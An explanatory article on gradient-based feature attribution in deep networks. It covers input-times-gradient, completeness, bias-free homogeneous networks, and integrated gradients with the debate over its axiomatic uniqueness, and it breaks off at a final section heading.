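# Completeness and path balance in gradient-based feature attribution for deep networks

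## What does it mean to divide a network's output among its inputs?

Feature attribution explains a single output of a trained neural network by assigning a score to every input feature, such as a pixel of an image or a word of a sentence. The list of scores, called the attribution, divides credit for the output among the features. A score is positive if the feature raised the output and negative if the feature lowered it. Gradient-based attribution computes the scores from the network's derivatives. Deep learning software already calculates derivatives during training, so the least demanding methods take about as much computation as one training step on one example.

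People use attributions to find out what a model relies on. In *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) computed attributions for a network that grades diabetic eye disease from photographs of the retina, and the scores concentrated on a few pixels that appear to be lesions. They used the same method on a network that sorts questions by the type of answer they call for, and found that it wrongly treated the word "charles" as evidence for a yes/no question.

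An attribution method gives each input feature a share of the network's output, and these shares may or may not add up to the whole output. For a linear model they do, apart from one constant, the bias. A deep network has biases in every layer, and in recent architectures a feature can influence the output through many paths at once, which makes the output much harder to divide among the inputs.

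### Layers, gradients and the chain rule

A network is a sequence of layers, each made of units. A unit multiplies its inputs by learned numbers called weights, sums the products and adds another learned number, the bias. For unit j the result is zⱼ = Σᵢ wⱼᵢxᵢ + bⱼ. The unit then applies a nonlinear function to zⱼ, commonly ReLU (rectified linear unit), which returns zⱼ if it is positive and 0 otherwise. The last layer of a classifier produces one number per class, the logit, and the softmax function converts the logits into probabilities. An attribution concerns just one of these numbers, such as the logit for "dog".

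The gradient of that number is the list of its partial derivatives, which give the rate at which the output changes when one feature changes very slightly and the others stay fixed. Software computes the gradient by applying the chain rule backward, starting at the output with the value 1 and multiplying by the local derivative at each step toward the input. The local derivative is the weight at a weighted connection, 1 at a ReLU with a positive input, and 0 at a ReLU with a negative input. When a value feeds several later units, the software adds the products coming back from them.

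A small network from Sundararajan and colleagues, f(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂)), illustrates the procedure. At x₁ = 3 and x₂ = 1, the outer ReLU receives 3 − 1 − 1 = 1, so the output is 1. All the ReLUs have positive inputs, so the backward calculation gives a derivative of 1 for x₁ and −1 for x₂. The bias of −1 appears in neither derivative because the derivative of a constant is zero.

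### Sensitivity and contribution

A feature's importance can mean how much the output would change if the feature changed slightly (sensitivity) or how much of the output the feature accounts for (contribution).

*Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) illustrates the difference with a forecast of the capital two investments will produce in ten years, C = 1.05x₁ + 10x₂. The sensitivities are 1.05 and 10, so an investor with a spare dollar should put it into x₂. But if x₁ is $100,000 and x₂ is $1,000, x₁ accounts for $105,000 of the final $115,000 and x₂ for only $10,000. Ranking the inputs by contribution therefore reverses their ranking by sensitivity, although both rankings are correct.

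Mamalakis, Barnes and Ebert-Uphoff (2022) observe in *Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods* that sensitivities and contributions also have different units. A sensitivity has units of output per unit of input, while a contribution has units of output, so only contributions can sensibly be expected to sum to the output. The literature uses different terms for this distinction. Ancona and colleagues write of "local" and "global" attribution. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020), which deals with text models, contrasts sensitivity with "saliency", although in work on images a "saliency map" is often just the gradient.

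The simplest model with a bias is f(x) = wx + b. If w = 2, x = 3 and b = 4, the output is 10. The sensitivity to x is 2, and the contribution of x is wx = 6. The remaining 4 is the bias, which does not depend on x and belongs to no feature. Adding features does not solve this, because a linear model with D features has D weights and one bias, and Srinivas and Fleuret (2019) point out in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* that D scores cannot summarize D + 1 parameters. An analyst can omit the bias, list it separately or spread it over the features, but spreading it requires a rule that the model does not supply.

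Even without an explicit bias, it can be hard to separate the part of the output that comes from the inputs from the part that is constant. Mamalakis and colleagues consider sin(x₁) + cos(x₂) at the point (0, 0), where the output is 1. The slope is 1 in x₁ and 0 in x₂, but the sine term equals 0 and the cosine term equals 1, so they attribute the output to x₂. However, neither feature differs from an all-zero baseline, so someone using that baseline may reasonably regard the 1 as a constant.

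### Input-times-gradient and completeness

Input-times-gradient is the most direct way of turning sensitivities into contributions. The score of a feature is its value multiplied by the derivative of the output with respect to it:

aᵢ = xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ

For a linear model, an input's score is its coefficient times its value, which practitioners have long inspected. The scores sum to the prediction minus the intercept, as Unofficial Google Data Science's *Attributing a deep network's prediction to its input features* explains. For the tiny network above, the scores are 3 × 1 = 3 and 1 × (−1) = −1. They sum to 2, and adding the bias of −1 gives the output of 1.

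In other cases the scores account for almost none of the output. Unofficial Google Data Science describes an image classifier that assigned a probability of 0.999961 to the label "fireboat", while the pixels' input-times-gradient scores summed to 0.000046. The probability had levelled off near its maximum, so small changes to the image barely moved it, and a method based on the slope at that point could attribute almost none of it to the pixels.

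Completeness is the property that the scores do add up. It comes in two forms:

- The scores sum to the output: Σᵢ aᵢ = f(x).
- The scores sum to the change in the output from a baseline x′: Σᵢ aᵢ = f(x) − f(x′).

A baseline is a reference input meant to represent the absence of features, such as an all-black image. The completeness error is the absolute difference between the two sides of the equation. For input-times-gradient on the tiny network, it is 1. Ancona and colleagues note that completeness is also called "summation to delta" and, in game theory, "efficiency".

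Subtracting the baseline output removes the bias of a linear model, since f(x) − f(0) = wx. The difference equals the full output whenever the baseline output is zero, so Sundararajan and colleagues recommend choosing a baseline with a score near zero. They see completeness as most clearly desirable when the model's numeric output matters and not only its top label, as when a model sets insurance premiums.

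The baseline also determines what an attribution explains. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) uses the example f = x₁x₂ at the input (1, 1). With a baseline of (0, 0), integrated gradients (a method that averages the derivative along a straight line from baseline to input) gives each feature ½. With a baseline of (1, 0), only x₂ changes, so it gets the full 1. Both attributions are complete, and the model and prediction are the same in both cases.

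Conservation extends completeness to every layer, so the credit a layer receives from above must equal the credit it passes down. The rules of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), a family of methods for passing credit backward, are usually designed to satisfy it. If the credit at the top equals the output and no layer creates or loses any, the features' scores must sum to the output, so conservation implies completeness. Completeness does not imply conservation, because scores can sum to the output without credit being passed from layer to layer.

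### The other axioms

Completeness fixes the total of the scores but not how that total is divided among the inputs. For the tiny network, scores of 100 and −99 would satisfy it. Sundararajan and colleagues therefore set out further requirements, or axioms, drawing on the economics of cost-sharing, which studies how to divide the cost of a joint project among its participants.

| Axiom | Requirement | Example |
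|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | If the input and the baseline differ in one feature and the outputs differ, that feature has a nonzero score. | 1 − ReLU(1 − x) rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 2, so x must get some credit. |
| Dummy | A feature that the function does not depend on has a score of zero. | In f(x₁, x₂) = 3x₁, the score of x₂ is 0. |
| Linearity | The scores for a weighted sum of two models are the same weighted sum of their scores. | A pixel that scores 2 in one model and 4 in another scores 3 in their average. |
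| Symmetry | Two features that are interchangeable in the function, and equal in both input and baseline, have equal scores. | In sigmoid(x₁ + x₂), with input (1, 1) and baseline (0, 0), x₁ and x₂ score the same. |
| Implementation invariance | Two networks with equal outputs for every input have identical scores. | ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂)) and ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂)) are the same function, so their scores must match. |

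The sensitivity axiom is poorly named, because it is a condition on contributions. The gradient measures sensitivity in the ordinary sense, yet it violates the axiom. In the table's example, the function is flat at x = 2, so its derivative there is zero. Completeness implies the axiom, because if only one feature changes, that feature must receive the whole change in the output.

Implementation invariance is independent of completeness. DeepLIFT, a relative of LRP, replaces the derivative at each nonlinearity with the change in the nonlinearity's output from the baseline divided by the change in its input. With input (3, 1) and baseline (0, 0), it gives x₁ and x₂ scores of 1.5 and −0.5 when the network has the form on the left of the table's last example, and 2 and −1 when it has the form on the right. Both pairs sum to 1, the correct total. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated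 Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) gives the usual objection, which is that scores that vary in this way may carry information about the architecture. That is a defect if the aim is to explain the function, but less obviously so if the aim is to explain how a particular network computes it.

### Residual connections, attention and LayerNorm

The transformer, the architecture behind current language models, adds several operations to the plain layers described so far.

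A residual connection adds a block's input h to its result F(h), giving h + F(h). The h term is the skip and the F(h) term is the branch. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) shows that the final state is therefore the initial state plus the sum of all the branch terms.

Attention moves information between tokens, which are the words or word pieces of a text. For each token, it computes positive weights that sum to 1 and uses them to average vectors derived from the tokens that this token can attend to. Unlike the weights of an ordinary layer, these weights depend on the input, so attention multiplies one input-dependent quantity by another. A gate, found in the feed-forward blocks of many transformers, also multiplies two values computed from the input.

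LayerNorm (layer normalization) puts the numbers in a token's vector on a standard scale by subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation, then applies a learned scale and shift. According to *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025), most models now use a variant called RMSNorm, which omits the subtraction and divides by the root mean square. In both versions, the divisor depends on every entry of the vector. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) describes a common arrangement in which each branch starts with normalization and the skip connection bypasses it.

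### Two meanings of "path"

The literature uses "path" for two unrelated things. An integration path is a curve through input space from the baseline to the input. A method accumulates gradients along this curve. The network stays fixed while its input changes, for example from a black image through dim versions of a photograph to the photograph itself.

A computational path is a route through a network's operations from an input to the output. For a fixed input, Ancona and colleagues describe the derivative of the output with respect to a feature as a sum over all the paths from that feature to the output, where each path contributes the product of the weights and local derivatives along it. For example, if a skip connection carries x unchanged and a parallel branch computes F(x) = 2x, the output is x + 2x. The skip contributes 1 to the derivative and the branch contributes 2, for a total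 of 3. At x = 4, the output is 12, with 4 from the skip and 8 from the branch.

Those credits satisfy path balance, meaning that the credits given to the computational paths that meet at an operation add up to the operation's output. This is easy to achieve for addition but harder for multiplication. If two computed values, 3 and 5, are multiplied, input-times-gradient credits each with the full 15, so the credits total 30.

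### Testing an attribution

Anyone can check with arithmetic whether the scores add up. Researchers usually use one of three tests to address the separate question of whether the scores describe the model well.

A deletion test removes features in order of their scores and measures how fast the model's prediction degrades. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced a remove-and-retrain test, ROAR, which removes the highest-scoring features from the whole dataset and measures how much accuracy a newly trained model loses. The test retrains the model because a model may fail on a damaged image only because it has never seen one. However, *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2023) found that the test favours blurry score maps. A comparison with segmentation masks measures how much the high-scoring pixels overlap with the object people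 have outlined, but the model may have used a different part of the image.

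## When do input-times-gradient scores add up to the output?

Input-times-gradient scores add up to the output whenever multiplying the whole input by a positive number multiplies the output by the same number. Mathematicians call this property positive homogeneity:

f(kx) = k · f(x) for every k > 0

If such a function returns 5 for some input, it returns 10 when every feature doubles and 2.5 when every feature halves. Many common networks nearly have this property, and removing their biases is often enough to make it exact.

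### The proof

Fix an input x and differentiate both sides of the equation with respect to k. On the left, each feature kxᵢ grows at the rate xᵢ, so the chain rule gives the sum of xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ, with the derivatives taken at the point kx. On the right, the derivative is f(x). Setting k = 1 gives

f(x) = Σᵢ xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ

The right-hand side is the sum of the input-times-gradient scores. This result is Euler's theorem on homogeneous functions, and it needs no baseline.

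Conversely, if the scores sum to the output at every point on the ray from zero through x, the derivative of f(kx)/k with respect to k is zero. The ratio is therefore constant, so f(kx) = k · f(x) for all k > 0. A network without this scaling property must fail completeness at some inputs, although its scores may add up at others.

For functions that scale by a power of k, so that f(kx) = kᵖ · f(x), the same derivation gives scores that total p times the output. Multiplying two inputs is the case p = 2, which is why the scores for 3 × 5 added up to 30 in the earlier example. Dividing the scores by p corrects the total, but a network that mixes terms with different values of p has no single p to divide by.

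### Which layers keep the property

A ReLU network without biases is positively homogeneous because each of its steps is. If the input doubles, every weighted sum in the first layer doubles too. Doubling a number does not change its sign, so the same ReLUs stay active and their outputs double. The next layer then receives doubled inputs, and the same reasoning applies to each layer up to the output. A bias prevents this scaling because Σwᵢxᵢ + b becomes 2Σwᵢxᵢ + b, which is not twice the original and may have a different sign.

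*Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2021) proves that the property holds for activation functions made of two straight pieces that meet at zero, and for pooling layers that average their inputs or select one by rank. It also shows that a skip connection can be written as part of a weight matrix, so residual networks can have the property too.

| Operation | What happens when its input doubles | Keeps the property? |
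|---|---|---|
| Convolution or weighted sum without a bias | The result doubles. | Yes |
| ReLU, leaky ReLU | The sign stays the same, so the result doubles. | Yes |
| Average pooling | The average doubles. | Yes |
| Max pooling | The same entry is still the largest, and its value doubles. | Yes |
| Skip connection around a homogeneous branch | Both terms double. | Yes |
| Added bias | The bias stays the same. | No |
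| Sigmoid | Going from 1 to 2 raises the result from 0.73 to 0.88. | No |
| Softmax | Going from logits (1, 0) to (2, 0) raises the first probability from 0.73 to 0.88. | No |

A classifier usually applies softmax last, so an analyst can avoid that failure by attributing the logit instead of the probability. Normalization takes more care. Batch normalization, a common layer in image networks, subtracts a stored mean, divides by a stored standard deviation, and applies a learned scale and shift. In a trained network, the mean and shift both act as biases. Markou (2026), in *Small, Bias-Free, Blind and Convolutional Denoiser*, kept only the division and scale, and used leaky ReLU instead of GELU, a smooth activation function that is not homogeneous.

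Markou then scaled the finished network's input and measured how far the new output was from the original output scaled by the same factor. The relative error was exactly 0 for powers of two and below 0.0001 for other factors, where it came from rounding. A single LayerNorm raised the error to about 0.9, because LayerNorm divides by a quantity that grows with its input and so cancels the scaling.

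### A worked example

The network f(x₁, x₂) = 2 ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂) has no biases. At the input (3, 1), the first ReLU receives 2 and the second receives 1, so the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. Both ReLUs are active, so the derivative with respect to x₁ is 2 and the derivative with respect to x₂ is −2 + 1 = −1. The scores are 3 × 2 = 6 and 1 × (−1) = −1, which sum to the output, 5. At (6, 2), the scores are 12 and −2, which again sum to the output, 10.

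Adding a bias of −1 inside the first ReLU gives 2 ReLU(x₁ − x₂ − 1) + ReLU(x₂). At (3, 1) the output falls to 3. Both ReLUs are still active, so the gradient is unchanged and the scores still sum to 5. The completeness error is 2, the size of the bias multiplied by the derivative of the output with respect to it.

The same accounting works for ReLU networks of any depth. *Hidden Activations are not Enough I* (Armenta, 2026) arranges it as a matrix with one row per class. Each row holds the input-times-gradient scores for that class, followed by one number for the combined effect of all the biases, and the row sums exactly to the class's logit. The completeness error of input-times-gradient is therefore the size of that last number. The section below on credit for biases discusses whether to keep that number separate or divide it among the features.

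### The same scores as integrated gradients

For a positively homogeneous network, input-times-gradient gives the same scores as integrated gradients with an all-zero baseline. With that baseline, integrated gradients multiplies each feature by the average of the output's derivative with respect to that feature, taken over the points αx as α runs from 0 to 1. Differentiating f(αx) = α · f(x) with respect to xᵢ, for α > 0, gives α times the derivative at αx on the left and α times the derivative at x on the right, so the two derivatives are equal. The average derivative along the line is therefore the derivative at the input.

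In the example without a bias, the gradient at the halfway point (1.5, 0.5) is again (2, −1), and integrated gradients also give 6 and −1. With the bias, the first ReLU is inactive for the first half of the line and active for the second, so the average derivatives along the line are 1 and 0. Integrated gradients then give 3 and 0, while input-times-gradient still gives 6 and −1, so the bias makes the two methods differ in both the total and how it is split between the inputs.

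Because integrated gradients and input-times-gradient give equal scores in a homogeneous network, input-times-gradient satisfies the same axioms there, including completeness, with much less computation. Sundararajan and colleagues report that integrated gradients takes 20 to 300 evaluations of the network, whereas input-times-gradient needs one forward and one backward pass.

### What removing the biases costs

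Hesse and colleagues tested this on three image classifiers: AlexNet, VGG16, and a version of ResNet-50 without normalization layers. They trained each one both with and without biases, using ImageNet, a collection of about 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 categories. They recorded top-5 accuracy (how often the correct label is among the model's five best guesses) and the average relative difference between the input-times-gradient scores and a numerical approximation of integrated gradients.

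| Network | Top-5 accuracy with biases | Top-5 accuracy without biases | Difference from integrated gradients with biases | Difference without biases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 79.21% | 78.54% | 79.0% | 1.2% |
| VGG16 | 90.44% | 90.25% | 97.8% | 0.4% |
| ResNet-50 | 92.56% | 91.12% | 93.8% | 0.0% |

The remaining differences in the last column come from the numerical approximation. When the network has biases, the two methods disagree almost completely, so input-times-gradient is a poor substitute for integrated gradients in an ordinary network.

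Hesse and colleagues call the loss of accuracy marginal, which is fair for VGG16, but the ResNet-50's error rate rose by about a fifth, from 7.4% to 8.9%. The same three researchers later used the stricter top-1 accuracy, which counts only the model's best guess, in *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2024). A ResNet-50 without batch normalization scored 75.81% with its biases and 73.51% without them.

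Homogeneity also changes how a network behaves. In the 2021 experiments, lowering the contrast of the test images sharply reduced the accuracy of the ordinary AlexNet but did not affect that of the bias-free one. Scaling down the normalized image multiplies all of the bias-free network's logits by the same factor, so the largest stays the largest, although the probabilities change. At an all-zero input, every logit is zero and softmax gives each of the 1,000 classes a probability of 0.001. The network therefore cannot favor any class there, which is a limitation if some classes are much more common than others. The zero baseline is also built in, so a feature whose value is near zero will usually get a low score even if that value is informative.

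### Using attributions during training

The main reason to want complete scores that are quick to compute is to use them during training. An attribution prior is a term in the training objective that penalizes unwanted attributions, such as credit given to the background of a photograph. Using one requires calculating attributions at every training step, so a method that needs dozens of gradients adds a lot of computation.

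Hesse and colleagues tried this on a US health survey of 13,000 people, using 118 medical attributes to predict whether a person would be alive ten years later. To simulate a shortage of data, they drew 200 datasets of 100 people each. The prior rewarded networks for concentrating their attributions on a few features, which helps prevent overfitting. Among the methods that need only one gradient evaluation, input-times-gradient on the bias-free network gave the best average predictions. Without the prior, removing the biases made almost no difference, so the gain came from the attributions.

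The strongest alternative was expected gradients, a variant of integrated gradients that averages over randomly drawn baselines. It needed about 32 baseline samples per step to match the bias-free network, and did slightly better with more. In a separate timing test on a ResNet-50, a training step took 1.12 seconds with 32 samples and 0.0086 seconds with the bias-free method, which makes expected gradients about 130 times slower. The bias-free network's advantage is therefore mostly faster training.

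Rao, Böhle and colleagues (2023), in *Studying How to Efficiently and Effectively Guide Models with Explanations*, trained a bias-free ResNet-50 on photographs to keep its positive attributions inside boxes that people had drawn around the objects. They used a bias-free network so that they could compute exact integrated gradients in one backward pass. On the PASCAL VOC dataset, the best such network placed 62.3% of its positive attribution inside the boxes, compared with 55.8% for an ordinary ResNet-50 with input-times-gradient. Their classification scores were nearly equal (F1 of 68.9% and 69.0%). Some of the guided bias-free networks both localized and classified better than they had before guidance.

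### Later bias-free networks

Rao and colleagues got their best result, 71.7% inside the boxes at an F1 of 79.4%, from another bias-free design, the B-cos network. Böhle, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *B-cos Alignment for Inherently Interpretable CNNs and Vision Transformers*, replace each weighted sum with

ŵᵀx · |cos(x, ŵ)|ᴮ⁻¹

where ŵ is the weight vector scaled to length 1 and B is usually greater than 1. The cosine measures how closely the input points in the direction of the weights, so a unit responds strongly only to inputs that resemble its weights. Scaling the input leaves the angle unchanged, so the unit is positively homogeneous. The explanation treats the cosine factor as a fixed coefficient, which turns each layer into a matrix, and the product of these matrices times the input equals the output. Böhle and colleagues left out biases because they would make this summary incomplete,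 and found that including them improved accuracy only slightly. Their strongest models exceeded 80% top-1 accuracy on ImageNet.

Wang, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *B-cos LM*, converted BERT and two related language models in the same way. They deleted every bias, including those in the attention blocks and LayerNorm, then fine-tuned the models to classify texts. The converted BERT lost at most about 1 percentage point of accuracy on two datasets and 4.21 points on the third, a set of film reviews. To test the explanations, they masked the highest-scoring words and measured the average fall in the predicted probability. On news articles, the average fall was 64.2 points with the B-cos scores and 26.9 with ordinary input-times-gradient on the same model. Deleting the biases does not make a transformer homogeneous, because softmax attention and LayerNorm remain.

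Most recent work on bias-free networks is about restoring images and sound, where homogeneity is attractive because it lets a network handle signals of unfamiliar strength. *Learning to reconstruct from saturated data* (2026), which deals with clipped audio and overexposed images, describes a network that had learned a reconstruction through its biases and failed when the signal was ten times weaker. Removing the biases fixed the problem. Markou's denoiser was trained on noise with a standard deviation of up to 64, with pixel values from 0 to 255, and still produced a large improvement at 200. Markou did not train a version with biases for comparison, so this result alone cannot show that the lack of biases was the cause.

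A wrapper can also make a network homogeneous without changing the network itself. In *Normalization Equivariance for Arbitrary Backbones, with Application to Image Denoising*, Saied and Fleuret (2026) subtract the input image's mean, divide by its standard deviation, run any network on the result, then multiply the output by the standard deviation and add the mean back. Doubling the image doubles its mean and standard deviation but leaves the inner network's input unchanged, so the final output doubles. Each output pixel therefore equals the sum of every input pixel times the output pixel's derivative with respect to it. The wrapper works even for a transformer with attention, LayerNorm and biases, and it added no measurable running time on a graphics processor.

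This completeness holds only for the wrapped function as a whole. Suppose the inner network returned a constant b for every input. The wrapper would multiply b by the standard deviation of the image, and input-times-gradient would divide the product among the pixels. The scores would add up to the output, but they would credit pixels for a value that the inner network had stored as a bias.

### Saturation

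Biases cause the worst completeness errors for input-times-gradient when they let the output level off. The earlier example for the sensitivity axiom, f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), rises until x = 1 and is flat after that. At x = 2 the output is 1, but the score of x is 2 × 0 = 0, so the completeness error is the entire output.

The function has two biases, one inside the ReLU and one outside. At x = 2 the ReLU is inactive, so the inner bias has no effect and the outer one supplies the whole output. At x = 0.5 the two biases cancel, leaving f(x) = x. The derivative there is 1, so the score is 0.5, equal to the output. An analyst who checked completeness only at inputs below 1 would find no error. At x = 2, integrated gradients gives x a score of 1, the full output, because it averages the slope over the interval from 0 to 2, including the part where the function rises.

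A homogeneous network cannot saturate in this way, because its output at kx is k · f(x) for k ≥ 0, which is linear along the ray from zero to the input. The output can still be locally flat in a single feature. For example, at (1, 3), the bias-free function 2 ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂) has an output of 3 and a gradient of (0, 1), so the input-times-gradient scores are (0, 3). These scores are complete and agree with integrated gradients, but they don't show that x₁ alone would produce an output of 2 if x₂ were 0.

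## Why do integrated gradients add up, and do the axioms single them out?

Integrated gradients add up because they account for the whole change in the output along the path from the baseline to the input. At each point, the derivatives divide the next small change in the output among the features, and a feature's score is the sum of its shares.

The same argument works for any smooth curve from the baseline to the input, so completeness gives no reason to prefer a straight line. Sundararajan and colleagues claimed that other axioms single it out. This claim is false as stated, and later work restored it only by adding axioms that a reasonable person could reject.

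### The formula and the proof

For an input x and a baseline x′, the integrated gradients score of feature i is

aᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ(x′ + t(x − x′)) dt

Here t runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input, so the integral is the average derivative along the straight line between them.

To prove completeness, let γ(t) be any smooth curve with γ(0) = x′ and γ(1) = x. By the chain rule, the output changes along the curve at the rate

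d/dt f(γ(t)) = Σᵢ ∂f/∂xᵢ(γ(t)) · γᵢ′(t)

where γᵢ′(t) is the speed at which feature i is moving. Integrating the left side from 0 to 1 gives f(x) − f(x′), by the fundamental theorem of calculus. Integrating the right side gives one integral per feature:

f(x) − f(x′) = Σᵢ ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ(γ(t)) · γᵢ′(t) dt

Each integral is the score of one feature, so the scores sum to the change in the output. On a straight line, γᵢ′(t) is always xᵢ − x′ᵢ, which gives the formula for integrated gradients. Other curves give other attribution methods, and all of them are called path methods.

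### One function, many complete attributions

The function f(x₁, x₂) = x₁x₂ rises from 0 at (0, 0) to 6 at (2, 3). The derivative with respect to each feature is the other feature's value, so a feature gets credit only if it changes while the other is nonzero.

| Integration path from (0, 0) to (2, 3) | Score of x₁ | Score of x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 3 | 3 |
| x₁ rises to 2, then x₂ rises to 3 | 0 | 6 |
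| x₂ rises to 3, then x₁ rises to 2 | 6 | 0 |
| x₁ rises to 3, x₂ rises to 3, then x₁ returns to 2 | −3 | 9 |

The scores in every row sum to 6. Lerma and Lucas (2021) explain this geometrically in *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients*. For a product of two features, the score of x₁ is the area under the path and the score of x₂ is the area above it. Paths that never turn back can therefore divide the 6 in any proportion. The path in the last row turns back and gives x₁ a negative score, even though raising x₁ never lowers the output in this region.

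### Where the proof needs care

The fundamental theorem of calculus requires some smoothness, and networks with ReLUs have kinks. Sundararajan and colleagues assumed only that the function is continuous and differentiable almost everywhere. Lerma and Lucas point out that this assumption is too weak. Cantor's staircase function meets both conditions and rises from 0 to 1, but its derivative is zero almost everywhere, so integrating the derivative gives 0.

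The corrected theorem requires the function to be Lipschitz continuous, which means the output never changes faster than some fixed rate, and differentiable at almost every point of the path. Common networks are Lipschitz continuous, at least over a bounded range of inputs, but they may not be differentiable at almost every point of the path. For max(x₁, x₂) with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 1), the two features are equal everywhere on the straight-line path, so the partial derivatives do not exist there and integrated gradients are undefined.

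Close to such a line, the scores exist but are unstable. At (1, 0.99), x₁ is the larger feature all along the line, so the scores are (1, 0). At (0.99, 1) they are (0, 1), although the output is 1 at both points. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn, 2022) proves that ReLU and max functions can cause this kind of jump, and that it cannot happen if the function's gradient changes at a bounded rate.

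### The original uniqueness claim

Sundararajan and colleagues first claimed that path methods are the only methods that satisfy completeness, linearity, dummy and implementation invariance. They then claimed that integrated gradients is the only path method that satisfies symmetry.

They took the claim about path methods from a theorem in the cost-sharing literature, which Friedman proved in *Paths and consistency in additive cost sharing* (2004). There, the features are the participants' demands and the function is the cost of meeting them. Lundstrom and colleagues explain that the theorem assumes that the cost is zero when nobody demands anything, that it never falls when a demand rises, and that nobody pays a negative share. Under these conditions, a method is complete, linear and satisfies dummy exactly when it is an average over monotone paths, along which each feature moves in only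 one direction.

A network's output can fall when a feature rises, so attribution methods must allow negative scores. Allowing them also admits paths that turn back. The overshooting path in the table satisfies all four axioms, yet it gives a negative score for a function that never decreases, which no average over monotone paths can do. Lundstrom and colleagues restored the theorem for networks by adding an axiom called non-decreasing positivity, which forbids negative scores when no feature's movement from baseline to input ever lowers the output. They left open whether every method that satisfies the original four axioms is an average over paths of any kind.

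Completeness implies the sensitivity axiom for monotone path methods, because they give unchanged features a score of zero, but it does not for every attribution rule. For example, a rule that always gives the whole change in output to the first feature is complete, but it violates sensitivity when only the second feature changes.

### Why symmetry does not force a straight line

One objection, noted by Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, is that averages over several paths can satisfy symmetry without being integrated gradients. The best-known example is the Shapley value, which switches features from baseline to input one at a time and averages the results over every possible order. Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledged this in their original paper. For min(x₁, x₂) with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 3), integrated gradients gives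 the full output of 1 to x₁, because x₁ is the smaller feature all along the straight line from baseline to input. The Shapley value gives each feature ½, because whichever feature is switched last produces the whole increase. Sundararajan and colleagues described the choice between these answers as somewhat subjective.

Their other reasons for rejecting the Shapley value were practical. An image of 100 by 100 pixels has 10,000 features, which can be switched in 10,000! (factorial) possible orders, and even one order takes 10,000 evaluations of the network. Switching pixels one by one also produces images unlike anything in the training data.

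The other objection is that even a single path can be symmetric without being straight. The symmetry axiom applies only when two features have equal inputs and equal baselines, so a path can do anything in other cases. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn give an example where feature i moves as

γᵢ(t) = x′ᵢ + (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · t^((xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²)

Two features that change by the same amount move together, so the method satisfies symmetry. But for the product x₁x₂ between (0, 0) and (2, 3), the path is (2t⁴, 3t⁹), and the scores are 24/13 and 54/13, or about 1.85 and 4.15. The straight line gives 3 and 3. Lerma and Lucas, who had found a similar counterexample, call theirs artificial and see no reason to use it instead of a straight line. Simplicity is a fair reason to prefer the straight line, but the theorem was supposed to justify that choice without appealing to simplicity.

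### The four repaired characterizations

In the 2025 *Journal of Machine Learning Research* version of their paper, Lundstrom and Razaviyayn give four sets of requirements and prove, for each set, that integrated gradients is the only method that satisfies it.

| Distinctive requirement | Full set of axioms |
|---|---|
| A single path | Symmetry and affine scale invariance, among methods that use one monotone path |
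| Proportionality | Linearity, completeness, non-decreasing positivity, affine scale invariance, proportionality |
| Symmetric monotonicity | Linearity, completeness, dummy, symmetric monotonicity |
| A rule for monomials | A fixed division of credit for products of powers, and continuity of Taylor approximation |

Affine scale invariance means that changing a feature's units does not change its score, so a temperature should get the same credit in Celsius as in Fahrenheit. This excludes the curved path above, whose exponents depend on the size of each feature's change and therefore on its units. The proof uses this invariance to rescale any baseline to (0, …, 0) and any input to (1, …, 1), provided that every feature differs between the two. Symmetry then forces all the features to move together, which makes the path straight. The Shapley value also satisfies both axioms, so the theorem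 excludes it only by requiring a single path.

Proportionality requires the scores to be proportional to the features' values when the baseline is zero and the output depends only on the sum of the features. For (x₁ + x₂)³ at (2, 3), the output is 125, and integrated gradients divides it into 50 and 75, in the ratio 2 to 3. The Shapley value gives 53 and 72. Proportionality is natural if the features are dollars from two investors in one fund, but Lundstrom and Razaviyayn concede that it seems less natural for machine learning, where features are often of different kinds.

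Symmetric monotonicity compares scores per unit of change in a feature. Suppose that, everywhere between baseline and input, the derivative of one function with respect to feature i is no greater than the derivative of another function with respect to feature j. Then the score of i divided by the change in i must be no greater than the score of j divided by the change in j. An unchanged feature must get a score of zero. In this form, the theorem covers analytic functions, which equal their Taylor series locally. For ReLU networks, it requires either the additional axiom of non-decreasing positivity or a version of symmetric monotonicity that does not rely on derivatives existing everywhere.

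The rule for monomials divides credit in proportion to the exponents. For x₁¹⁰⁰x₂ with a zero baseline, x₁ gets 100/101 of the output and x₂ gets 1/101, whereas the Shapley value gives half to each. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn consider the division by exponent equitable because x₁ enters the multiplication 100 times. But setting either feature to zero removes the whole output, which is an equally good argument for dividing it in half. Continuity of Taylor approximation extends the rule to every analytic function by requiring the scores of a function's Taylor polynomials to approach the scores of the function.

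The axioms therefore single out integrated gradients only if we accept one of these further requirements. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn think it unlikely that any one attribution method is best, and they see their distinctive axioms as a guide to when integrated gradients is preferable.

### How far complete methods can differ from input-times-gradient

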